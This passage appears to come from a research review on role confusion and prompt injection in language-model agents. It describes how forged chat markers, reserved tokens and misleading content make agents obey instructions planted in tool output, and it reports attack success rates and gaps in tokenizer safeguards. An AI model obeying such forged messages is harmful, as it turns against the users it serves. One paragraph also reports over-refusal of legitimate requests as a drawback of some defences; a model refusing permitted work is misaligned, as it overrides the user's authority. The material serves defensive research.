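Ye and colleagues needed another approach for ordinary prompt injection, because users have no uniform style to remove. They gave a gpt-oss-20b agent a web page to summarise and hid the same unauthorised instruction in the page each time. They changed only the surrounding text, across 212 variants in which the instruction was labelled as coming from the user, a tool or another source, or was given no source. They then averaged the user score over the words of the instruction.

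These claims affected the score even though the real markers always labelled the text as "tool". Variants presented as coming from the user made up 24 percent of all variants but the entire top 5 percent by user score. In 1,000 trials, the agent carried out the instruction 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

The user score also predicted success among variants that claimed the same source. In a regression that controlled for the claimed role, raising the score by ten percentage points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

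This experiment is better controlled than the rewording test because the instruction never changes. For the same reason, it doesn't test style in the usual sense. The score changes because of what the surrounding text says about the instruction. The result supports the broader claim that models accept cues any writer can supply, but not the narrower claim that they rely on how text sounds.

It also leaves open what the user score represents. Models learn to treat text inside user markers as something to act on, so the score might partly reflect whether a passage is an instruction to follow, not who wrote it. (Whether the role reading causes obedience at all is a matter of dispute.)

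### How far the finding generalises

All 1,000 agent trials used gpt-oss-20b, which may be an unusually favourable case because Ye and colleagues single it out as especially good at separating all the roles. They note that every model they tested separates user text clearly from assistant text, but fewer have a clear linear direction for reasoning. The four models they probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it isn't clear that the same pattern holds in the largest models.

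A comparison of two models suggests that the link between the user score and behaviour doesn't always hold. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used a similar probe to compare injected instructions with the legitimate content next to them in the same tool message. In gpt-oss-20b, the injected text looked more like tool output than its surroundings did in 96 percent of samples, which one would not expect if the model mistook it for a user's message. But successful injections had higher user scores than failed ones in all 12 layers examined, which supports the prediction of Ye and colleagues. In Qwen3-30B, the user score did not predict success. A closely related Qwen model showed the same strong effect of style on the user score in the four-model test, so style can evidently influence the score even when the score doesn't predict what the model does.

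Models also differ in how much they rely on style when asked directly about a message's source. Edelman and colleagues merged consecutive messages from real agent conversations into one, which put some of the text under the wrong role. They then asked the model whether the message containing a particular snippet was a tool result. Misleading content often fooled GPT-5.4 but hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash. Imitation markers around random web text did fool Gemini, so it wasn't reading the reserved tokens reliably either, and style alone can't explain role confusion in every model.

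### Recognising a role or recognising an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injected instruction. With role perception, the model recognises that the text came from a tool and ignores the command, however worded. With attack memorisation, it recognises the command as a familiar kind of attack. Only role perception should protect the model against attacks unlike any in its training.

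Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend on memorisation. They point out that models with nearly perfect scores on fixed tests still fail almost every time against people who can keep adapting their attacks. Their own results fit this explanation, since the models that resisted known attacks failed against a new one.

They also argue that memorisation has drawbacks. If a model learns to distrust text that resembles its own reasoning but can't use the markers to tell the two apart, it must also distrust its real reasoning. That reasoning then becomes a less reliable guide to what the model will do, which makes the model harder for people to monitor. Similarly, a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse a legitimate one, substituting its own judgement for the user's authority.

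Some informal evidence supports this concern. In the write-up, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models can now mostly resist imitated reasoning. But the models still seem to rely on style to do so, by detecting that the text doesn't sound like their own reasoning. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on their reasoning and on roles in general.

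The distinction is useful, but the two categories don't cover every case. Better role perception wouldn't help a model that identifies tool output correctly and obeys it anyway. A model may also combine the markers with other cues, as the four-model test suggests, and so perceive roles imperfectly instead of not at all. A high failure rate against determined attackers shows that a defence is weak, but not which of these possibilities explains the weakness.

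### Why conversations have roles

In a section added after the conference version, Ye and colleagues propose a general theory of roles. They argue that roles separate competing objectives so that training can pursue each independently.

Separate roles let developers train reasoning and answers differently, for example. Good reasoning may be long and messy, with dead ends, while a good answer should be clear and short. If both were in the same message, a reward for concise answers would discourage exploration.

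The theory explains the boundary between user and assistant in a similar way. The activation at an assistant's token has to both provide context for later tokens and predict the next one. The model never has to predict the user's words, so activations there can serve comprehension alone. The boundary between user and tool separates instructions from information. In this theory, role confusion occurs when such a separation fails, and prompt injection is the case in which the objectives concern authority.

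The theory describes what roles do now, not why developers introduced them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that roles were added one at a time to solve practical problems. The theory does suggest an experiment. Coding agents often write a plan and then abandon it. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the plan being stored in the tool role, whose text models learn to treat as temporary information. If they are right, agents should follow their plans more closely if they have a separate planning role and are trained to treat plans as commitments. Ye and colleagues propose such a role but haven't tested it.

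The theory may also help explain why style is such a strong cue. Training each role for a different purpose gives it a more distinctive style, such as terse reasoning or polished answers. The better training separates the roles, the more accurately a model can identify a role from style alone.

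## The view that reserved markers carry authority of their own

Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that markers are a weaker cue than style to who wrote a passage, but developers have expected more of them. *Control Tokens*, Mistral AI's guide to its tokenizers, explains that the company stopped writing its markers as ordinary text because each one took up about three tokens and a user could type one into a message. Mistral's newer markers exist only as token numbers, and the guide lists resistance to prompt injection among the benefits.

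This protects a model only if it reacts differently to a reserved token than to the same characters in ordinary tokens. A model that relied on style, or on the visible text of a marker, would treat the two alike. Zhan and colleagues gave models identical text in both encodings. In three of four model families, reserved tokens made the models far more likely to obey a forged message.

### One text, two encodings

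The experiment uses InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a model receives a user's task and a simulated tool result containing an instruction the user never gave. The attack succeeds if the model's next response calls the tool the attacker named. Some attacks are meant to cause direct harm and others to steal data. Zhan and colleagues added forged markers to the tool result so that the instruction appeared to come in a new message. The markers reached the model as reserved tokens in one condition and as ordinary tokens in the other.

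The ordinary encoding is 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might change a model's behaviour by itself. A third condition controls for this. It keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into unusual pieces until the total length matches. The measure is the difference in attack success between the two conditions of equal length:

$$\Delta = \text{success}_{\text{reserved, lengthened}} - \text{success}_{\text{ordinary}} .$$

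If the unusual pieces confuse the model, they lower the first term and make the gap look smaller than it is. Such confusion is usually mild in these model families. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split whole prompts at random into smaller tokens in *Broken Tokens?*. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93 percent of its performance and Llama-3.1-8B kept 88 percent.

Zhan and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times on the same 400 cases and counted a gap only if it was significant in every run. The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points. "Plain labels" means the injected text had role labels in plain words and no markers.

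| Model | Attack | Reserved | Reserved, lengthened | Ordinary | Plain labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harm | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harm | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | harm | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
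| Seed-OSS-36B | theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | harm | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

The extra tokens changed the results by at most 1.7 points, while the encoding of the markers changed them by 39 to 66 points in the first three families. In Llama and Seed-OSS, forged markers in ordinary tokens were even less effective than plain labels. Zhan and colleagues also placed the extra tokens right next to the markers to test whether disruption there caused the gap. This reduced the gap noticeably only in Llama, where it stayed above 40 points.

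In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, markers in ordinary tokens raised success by about 50 points over plain labels, and the reserved encoding added only 8 points for direct harm and nothing measurable for theft. Capitalising one letter in each ordinary-token marker lowered success by 39 points in Qwen3-8B but changed it by less than 10 in the other families, so Qwen evidently responds to the marker's text. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two encodings also varied with the forged message, from zero to 19 points across three versions. It was 18 points for direct harm in the larger Qwen3-32B.

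The effect is smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete tasks in which an attack counts only if it achieves its goal. Across 409 task-attack pairs, the gap was 10 points in Qwen3-8B and 7 in Qwen3-32B. In Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers tested only on banking tasks, it was 12 points. Attacks succeed less often in this setting to begin with, which limits how large the gap can be.

### What reasoning does for Qwen

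Qwen3-8B normally reasons before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched this reasoning off, the gap in success between reserved and ordinary tokens for direct harm widened from 8 to 50 points. Success with reserved tokens rose slightly. With ordinary tokens, success fell from 75 to 36 percent, and the share of responses without any tool call rose from 25 to 64 percent.

With reserved tokens, the model still called the attacker's tool in about 86 percent of cases, so it had not lost the ability to call tools. Zhan and colleagues infer that Qwen can recognize from the text that a new message has begun, but often only by reasoning, whereas the reserved token takes effect without reasoning. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment shows that reasoning matters but not what the model reasons about. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly, with its gap growing from 18 to 35 points.

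### Why an earlier test found no effect

Deng and colleagues (2026) had already compared the two encodings in Qwen3-8B and found almost no difference. When they split each marker into single characters, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own cases and got almost the same result, a fall from 99.998 to 99.860 percent. But when they let the model respond freely, splitting the markers this way lowered success by 54 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability itself fell from 96 to 56 percent. They attribute the earlier result to a ceiling effect, since the probability was above 99 percent in every Qwen case and could hardly show a change.

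The way they reproduced the measurement may be another reason. They supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the probabilities of the available tool names. This skips the model's reasoning and its decision whether to call a tool at all, and the experiment without reasoning suggests that the encoding strongly affects that decision.

The 54-point drop also qualifies the finding that Qwen relies on a marker's text. Qwen recognises that text when it is split into ordinary tokens in the usual way, but much less reliably when it is split into single characters.

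### Replacing the vector at a marker

The model receives a reserved token only as an input vector, so Zhan and colleagues tested whether that vector produces the effect. They took the sequence with the reserved tokens and replaced only the vector at each marker's position, leaving the role words and all other text unchanged. The table shows success over all 510 direct-harm cases.

| Input at the marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
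|---|---|---|
| The marker's own reserved vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| The vector of another reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The average vector of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| No replacement, marker in ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The Qwen results are too close together to conclude much from them. In Llama, the average of the vectors for the ordinary pieces of the marker's text recovered less than a third of the difference between the two encodings, so the reserved vector isn't simply a compact version of that text. A different reserved token's vector worked nearly as well as the original.

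For Llama, that other token was one that introduces built-in tool calls, and for Qwen it was the end-of-text token. Neither normally opens a message from a user or developer. The same vector also replaced every marker in the forged text, so the model could no longer use these vectors to tell opening markers from closing ones. The remaining signal must have been general, closer to marking the start of a new turn than to identifying the user.

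### How the vector acquires its meaning

A reserved marker has little or no meaning before a model trains on conversations. In the two language models described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the markers' vectors started as random numbers and stayed unchanged throughout pretraining. This caused no trouble in the smaller model, XS.2, but in M.1 the mismatch with ordinary vectors made training unstable. The developers therefore reset each marker's vector to the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it out, then gave the new vectors a 100-step warm-up before the main chat training.

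In M.1, then, a marker begins chat training as the kind of average that performed poorly in Llama. Whatever authority it gains beyond that must come from training. (Llama's markers may have started differently.)

Zhan and colleagues looked for this change in three pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Base models don't end their turn, so their full responses can't be scored in the same way. The researchers again supplied the beginning of a tool call and used logits to measure how much the model favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Adding $d$ to the difference between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^d$.

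| Model | Gap before instruction tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

A positive gap means that reserved markers push the model towards the attacker's tool more than ordinary tokens do. The gap was not clearly positive in any of the three base models, and it was negative in two. Instruction tuning raised it in all three. Zhan and colleagues explain that reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries during this training, so a model can learn to treat the markers' vectors as a sign that a new message with instructions has begun.

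The direction of the shift is more informative than its size, because a measurement that starts inside a tool call seems to miss much of the effect here too. In the tuned Seed-OSS-36B, the gap multiplies the ratio of probabilities by only $e^{0.33}$, or about 1.4, yet the model had a gap of 59 points in complete responses.

### A new message or a particular speaker

Zhan and colleagues also changed the forged message's role from system to user. The gap changed by less than 3 points in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the idea that the reserved token marks a boundary, since both models' templates put the role in a separate, ordinary word.

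GLM-4.5 has a different reserved token for each role, so its vectors could identify the speaker. The gap between the reserved and ordinary encodings was 59 points for a system message and 34 for a user message. The gaps differed because the ordinary encoding succeeded 36 percent of the time with the user marker and 11 percent with the system marker. With reserved tokens, success was about the same for both roles.

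However, users and developers can both give a model instructions, so a model that tracks roles correctly might obey either. A forged tool message is a better test because tool output has no authority to give instructions. Zhan and colleagues compared forged tool and system messages in four models while studying a different question. With reserved tokens, the forged tool message succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than the forged system message, so the kind of message matters a great deal. In GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the reserved encoding also raised the tool message's success rate by only 16 and 9 points, compared with about 60 for the system message.

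The two forgeries differ in more than their role, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of role. But the comparison suggests that the reserved token signals a new message, while the role word, the type of marker and the content determine how much authority the message gets. If so, style could strongly influence which role a model perceives even though reserved tokens strongly influence whether it obeys a forged message.

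### The same claim under different roles

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the role matters, using the planted errors described at the start. They tested nine models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic problem, in 12 combinations of 30 tasks each. They kept only tasks in which the model failed, over the next two turns, to correct the claim planted in its reasoning.

In the baseline, the model received only the request to check its work. In the other conditions, a copy of the claim came before the request, in a user message, a tool result or a memory block in a system message. Another language model judged whether the response explicitly rejected the claim. The table shows the rejection rates for six of the combinations.

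| Model and task | Baseline | User message | Tool result | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one new role raised the rate significantly, with gains of 23 to 93 points. The other two had baselines of 67 and 77 percent, which left less room for improvement. After a correction for the number of comparisons, nine combinations still showed a significant gain.

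Repetition explains little of this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 7 points, while a user message containing only the claim raised it by 27. Starting a new message is not enough by itself either. User messages and tool results both do so, yet Llama rejected the arithmetic claim in 60 percent of cases when it came from the user and in 3 percent when it came from a tool. The tool result was labelled as a calculator's, which might explain part of the difference on arithmetic, but the difference was also large on logic problems, where a calculator has no special authority.

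The memory block is harder to interpret because much of its effect came from its label. In Qwen2.5-72B, adding brackets, a short prefix or meaningless tags to the claim, without changing its role, raised the rate to between 33 and 40 percent, slightly more than a system message with a nonsense label did.

These figures measure whether a model openly rejects a claim, not whether the claim misleads it. In the arithmetic baselines, Llama and Qwen gave the correct final answer in 70 and 77 percent of cases respectively, usually without mentioning the error, and changing the role did not significantly affect this. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can often check a claim in their own reasoning but less readily treat it as something to answer.

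The role made more difference in a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved. The model adopted a false claim in 83 percent of cases when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and in at most 3 percent when it came from another role. Adding one instruction to trust the memory block raised the lower rate to 70 percent, so the model's resistance to false claims from other roles isn't dependable.

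Chen and colleagues changed the reserved markers, role words and message position together, so their results don't show how much the markers contributed. A linear probe on Qwen's final layer failed to predict which responses would reject the claim, so the internal mechanism remains unknown.

### The tokenizer safeguard and its gap

If reserved tokens make a forged message more effective, the software that runs a model can weaken the forgery by encoding untrusted text without those tokens. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that failing to do so allows attacks like SQL injection, in which a database executes a user's text as a command. Since August 2023, Hugging Face's software has had an option that splits marker text into ordinary tokens. The option is off by default, according to the official documentation,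 *Tokenizer*.

Even when a developer turns the option on, it covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many configurations list the markers around tool calls and tool results as regular additions to the vocabulary, so each marker still reaches the model as a single reserved token. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, the option left at least one marker for tools or reasoning intact. Those 33 are used by 255 of the 400 models, including Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss.

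Tool markers surround the text an agent can trust least, such as web pages. In the four models Zhan and colleagues tested, forged tool markers were 9 to 20 points more effective as reserved tokens than as ordinary ones.

To close the gap, they built an encoder that processes untrusted text separately and never produces a reserved token from it. The encoder left 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo unchanged, so it shouldn't affect ordinary use except where a text quotes markers, such as documentation about chat templates. A determined attacker can still regain much of the effect.

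## Whether attention to markers explains role confusion

If the serving software keeps reserved tokens out of untrusted text, a model can reliably tell who sent a message by finding the latest reserved opening token and reading the role word after it. Yet models still confuse roles. The errors should come from misleading content if models recognise speakers by style, or from imitation markers if they rely on markers. Attention sinks suggest a third explanation, that a model uses the real markers but loses track of the speaker when too little attention reaches them.

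### Two attention layers are enough

Edelman and colleagues prove that a very small transformer can follow the reliable rule. The model has two attention layers with one head each, no working MLPs and a residual stream of 12 numbers. While it writes a reply, it has to identify whether the previous message came from the user or a tool.

The first head attends almost entirely to the token just before the current one, so a role word can record whether a reserved opening token precedes it. The second head looks for role words with such a record. It gives each position $j$ the score

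$$\kappa j + \beta\,\bigl(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}}\bigr).$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. The term $s_j^{\text{real}}$ is close to 1 if the token follows a reserved opening token, and $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is close to 1 if it follows an imitation of one. The constant $\kappa$ gives more weight to later positions, $\beta$ gives more weight to role words that open a message, and $\eta$ sets how much an imitation counts.

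When $\eta$ is zero, a role word after a reserved token scores about $2\beta$ plus a recency bonus. The word "user" in the middle of a web page scores only about $\beta$ plus its bonus. Edelman and colleagues set $\beta$ to $2\kappa T$, where $T$ is the maximum conversation length. The recency bonus never exceeds $\kappa T$, so it can't make up the difference. Among the role words that follow a reserved token, the latest scores highest, and the head copies its role.

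When $\eta$ is one, the same head also accepts imitations. But in a conversation without imitations, both settings produce identical activations and predictions, so training on such conversations favors neither setting.

The same network can also ignore the markers and judge by content. For this it gives each ordinary token $x$ the score

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_{\text{user}}(x)}{D_{\text{tool}}(x)},$$

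which compares how often the token occurs in user messages and in tool output. A word three times as common in user messages scores about 1.1, and one three times as common in tool output scores about −1.1. The first head averages the scores of nearby tokens, and a positive average points to the user.

| Rule | Ordinary message | Content typical of another role | Imitation marker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
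| Judge by content | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Read the role word after the latest marker, real or imitation | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Read the role word after the latest reserved marker | right | right | right | right |

The entries for the content rule hold with high probability, provided that the roles use sufficiently different words.

### Which cues mislead which models

Edelman and colleagues tested large models with the attribution question described earlier, which they call "who said what". The task is to identify whether the message containing a snippet was a tool result, and the model's answer is whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability in its output.

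One condition merges real agent messages so that some of the text falls under the wrong role, which makes the content misleading without adding imitation markers. In the other condition, every message consists of random web text, which gives no clue to the sender, and imitation markers surround part of it. The researchers tried several styles of imitation marker and reported the most effective one for each model.

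GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading content than on imitation markers, while Gemini 3.6 Flash made more on imitation markers. Qwen3.5-27B answered every question about unaltered conversations correctly and every question in both misleading conditions incorrectly. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so Qwen must have been consistently following the misleading cue.

No single explanation fits all these results. Ye and colleagues' claim that style outweighs markers fits GPT-5.4 better than Gemini, whose errors come from false structure. Qwen fails on both style and false structure.

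The comparison between models is less certain than the errors. Edelman and colleagues note that the results depend on how they word the question, and choosing the most effective imitation makes the second condition harder than the first.

When asked where a piece of text came from, a model may also name a different source from the one it assumes when it acts. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B at first attributed part of a tool message to the wrong speaker exactly when that part had misled them into acting. But when the injected text also tried to influence the attribution answer, Gemma almost never named the wrong source, and Qwen did so only 25 percent of the time. Asking a model about a source therefore measures what it assumes only when nothing in the conversation interferes with the answer.

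### Forged requests compared with real ones

In tests with agents, Edelman and colleagues combined both cues, making text in a tool result look and read like a new user message. Because some of the requests were harmful enough that a model might refuse them from anyone, the researchers also had the real user send each request, and divided the forgery's success rate by that of the real message. The table shows results for the office tasks in AgentDojo, with more than 100 pairs of tasks per model.

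| Model | Real user | Forged message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Four of the six models obeyed the forged message about as often as the real one. (Opus 5's ratio above 100 percent is within the margin of error.) Opus 5 obeyed the forgery less than a third of the time, which would look fairly safe without the comparison to the real message. The ratio suggests that it refuses many of these tasks because of their content, regardless of who seems to be asking.

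The forged text never contained reserved tokens, but the setup was more permissive than AgentDojo's default, which alters some characters in tool results. Under the default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 87 percent, and the attack did not work on Opus 5. With another common data format for tool results, the ratios were 83 percent for GPT-5.4 and 84 percent for Opus 5.

In a second set of 24 simpler tasks, each task could serve as the user's request or the forged one. Five models carried out the forged task in at least 98 percent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 72.5 percent.

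Role confusion would produce these high rates, but so would a model that recognised the text as tool output and obeyed it anyway. A third condition that plainly presents the same request as part of the tool result would distinguish the two explanations.

### A toy model that replaces one shortcut with another

To see how training leads a model to one rule or another, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on artificial conversations. A program draws each token of a message independently, using word frequencies set by the sender's role. The frequencies in a reply also depend on whether it answers a user or a tool, so the model has to identify the previous sender to predict the reply well.

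Training had three stages:

1. Pretraining took 500 steps. Nine in ten conversations had no markers at all, like most web text. The rest had role words and markers in ordinary tokens. The model learned to predict every token.
2. Instruction tuning took 200 steps. Every message now had reserved markers, and the model learned to predict only the content of the assistant's messages.
3. Training against misleading content took 400 steps. In half of the conversations, user or tool messages had content typical of the other role, while the correct reply still depended on the true role.

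After instruction tuning, the model was almost perfect on ordinary conversations. Misleading content caused errors, though imitation markers alone did not. Its attention maps help explain this difference, since nearly all of its attention when predicting a reply went to nearby content tokens and little went to the markers and role words.

After the third stage, the model handled misleading content well, but imitation markers now misled it. The attention maps had also changed. The model now attended to the latest role word that appeared to open a message, whether a reserved token or an imitation came before it. Combining misleading content with imitation markers misled the model after both stages, though slightly less often after the third.

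The model had moved from the first rule in the earlier table to the second. The last two stages contained no imitation markers, so they neither penalised the second rule nor rewarded the third. Three-layer models behaved similarly.

The maps average 64 separately trained models and leave out the weaker connections. Attention weights alone can be misleading, because a token can receive a lot of attention but add little to the output if its value vector is small, as happens at sinks. But the model's errors changed in the way one would expect from the maps, which makes the interpretation more convincing.

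The design makes the second rule easy to learn, because a tenth of the pretraining conversations used as genuine markers the same strings that later served as imitations. Including these conversations is a reasonable simplification, since real web text contains plenty of dialogue with typed speaker labels. Training without them would show how much they contribute.

Attention explains role confusion in this toy model because the model has learned to attend to the wrong place when identifying the speaker. It would make the same errors without attention sinks, which are tokens that absorb spare attention.

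### Fine-tuning a large model

Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B on the attribution question, one using misleading content and the other using imitation markers. They tested both versions with a new wording of the question and kinds of misleading text that neither had seen. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitation markers |
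|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each version learned to reliably avoid the kind of error it had trained on, with little transfer to the other kind. A model that followed the reliable rule would score 100 percent in every row, because that rule ignores both content and imitations. The version trained on imitations recognised every new imitation but got every case of misleading content wrong. It may have learned to notice markers spelled out in ordinary tokens without learning to identify the sender from the reserved ones.

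This only partly fits the toy model, which became newly vulnerable to imitations when trained against misleading content. Qwen3.5-27B already failed on every imitation, so its results can show a lack of transfer but not a trade-off. The results also concern answers about a source, and an agent might act differently.

### Role confusion where sinks are weak

If strong sinks caused role confusion, models with weak sinks should be less prone to it. Gated attention and the learned term in gpt-oss might weaken sinks, because they give heads another way to contribute almost nothing.

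Qwen lists Qwen3.5-27B's 64 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated attention layer. Hugging Face's software guide *Qwen3.5* describes Gated DeltaNet as linear attention. Layers of this kind update a running summary of the text instead of weighing each earlier token separately. Three quarters of the model's layers therefore have no attention weights that could concentrate on a particular marker.

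Yet Qwen3.5-27B got every misleading question wrong. The experiments on style showed that the gpt-oss models also confuse roles. *Heads of Security* reports that role probes often misclassified tool output in gpt-oss-20b, even during harmless AgentDojo tasks.

These cases count against sinks as a cause only if the sinks are actually weak, which the design doesn't guarantee. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, tried a learned term like the one in gpt-oss. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the first token remained the main sink in several heads, and the company left the term out of its final design partly for this reason. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive a lot of attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has a learned term. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026),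 a gate halved the largest activations but changed attention to the first token by no more than the usual variation between training runs.

Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, measured sinks in both model families. In gpt-oss, the layers with unrestricted attention kept attending to the first token. The layers with a 128-token window could not attend to it once it fell outside the window. Given these results and the earlier reports of sinks in gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss is a poor example of a model without sinks.

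Yang and Song examined Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture as Qwen3.5-27B, according to Hugging Face. They counted a layer as having a sink if at least half of its heads gave the first token more than 30 percent of their attention on average. Of 50 prompts with 64 tokens each, 45 produced a sink in at least one of the model's 16 gated attention layers. With 256 tokens, only 27 did.

Those sinks were also short-lived. At 256 tokens, 11 of the 50 prompts had a sink at layer 15 and none had one at layer 19, the next gated attention layer. The same thing happened later in the network, where 11 prompts had a sink at layer 47 and none had one at layer 51. In older Llama models, the sink persists through most of the network.

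Sinks in Qwen3.5-27B are therefore probably weak and intermittent as well. The two models share an architecture but have different weights, so this is an inference. If it is correct, role confusion does not require a strong, lasting sink at the first token.

Yang and Song's measurements don't fully support that conclusion because they cover only the first position, not later markers. Qwen3.5-27B also differs from older models in many ways, so even if its sinks are weak, something else might cause its errors. A fairer comparison would give the same chat training to two models that differ only in their gates, such as one of the matched pairs Qiu and colleagues built, and then test how well each identifies who said what.

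### Changing attention to the first token

A more direct approach is to change the attention that a sink receives and observe what the model does. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, multiplied the first token's attention weight $a_0$ by a factor $\gamma$ and rescaled all the weights so that they still summed to one:

$$a_0' = \frac{\gamma a_0}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}, \qquad a_i' = \frac{a_i}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0} \quad (i \ge 1).$$

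They selected the heads and the factor using labelled examples from each task. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy on seven classification tasks by about 12 points, from 59.6 percent. The score on MT-Bench, which rates answers in multi-turn conversations out of 10, rose from 7.80 to 7.97.

Whether more attention to the first token helps or hurts a model's performance depends on the task. Giving it more attention improved sentiment judgments of film reviews, while giving it less improved answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. The effect also differed between individual heads.

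None of these tasks tests whether a model can identify who is speaking. The formula also suggests that the method might be a poor remedy for role confusion, because it scales attention to every token after the first by the same factor. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token, 12 percent to the user's message and 8 percent to a tool result. Halving the first token's weight before rescaling leaves it with 67 percent, while the user's message gets 20 percent and the tool result 13. The ratio between the message and the tool result stays at three to two. Any shift in attention from one speaker to the other would have to arise indirectly, in later layers.

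Yang and Song also changed an attention sink directly, by altering the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b in one layer without adding new directions to them. Attention to the first token then rose in later layers for all 30 test prompts. They measured attention and how much the output changed overall, but not whether the model followed instructions.

### Attention to the instructions themselves

Other studies measure attention to the text of an instruction rather than to its markers. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared normal inputs with prompt injections in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In certain heads, the last token of the prompt normally attended to the original instruction, but during an attack it attended more to the injected one. The more successful a type of attack was, the less attention the original instruction received.

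This pattern led to a detector that flags an input when attention to the original instruction falls. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it on agents in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance. The detector averaged 0.97 across five models on a set of short, single-message attacks, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where injections are embedded in long tool results.

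Part of the reason is that attention can shift in either direction. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42 percent of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of their attention during AgentDojo attacks. On short attacks, nearly all the informative heads gave it a smaller share. A classifier that could use both kinds of head scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on examples from it. Attention in these models therefore differs between attacks and normal inputs, but not because it always drifts away from the user. (The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, and a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction when the researchers resampled it.)

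Markers can also shift attention between speakers. In *ChatInject* (2025), putting imitation markers around an injected instruction raised its share of Qwen3's attention to the two competing instructions from 47 to 54 percent.

All of these are correlations. A model might obey an instruction because it attends to that instruction, or it might attend to the instruction because earlier layers have already selected it as the one to follow. The second explanation is quite possible, since the model has to prepare its reply at the last token of the prompt.

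### Gates that know the true source

*Heads of Security* comes closest to a causal test. Its researchers kept the weights of gpt-oss-20b fixed and added small gates that change how much each head attends to trusted text, untrusted text and chat-template tokens. The software gives the gates each token's group label. The researchers trained the gates on pairs of replies, one that follows the user and one that follows an injected instruction.

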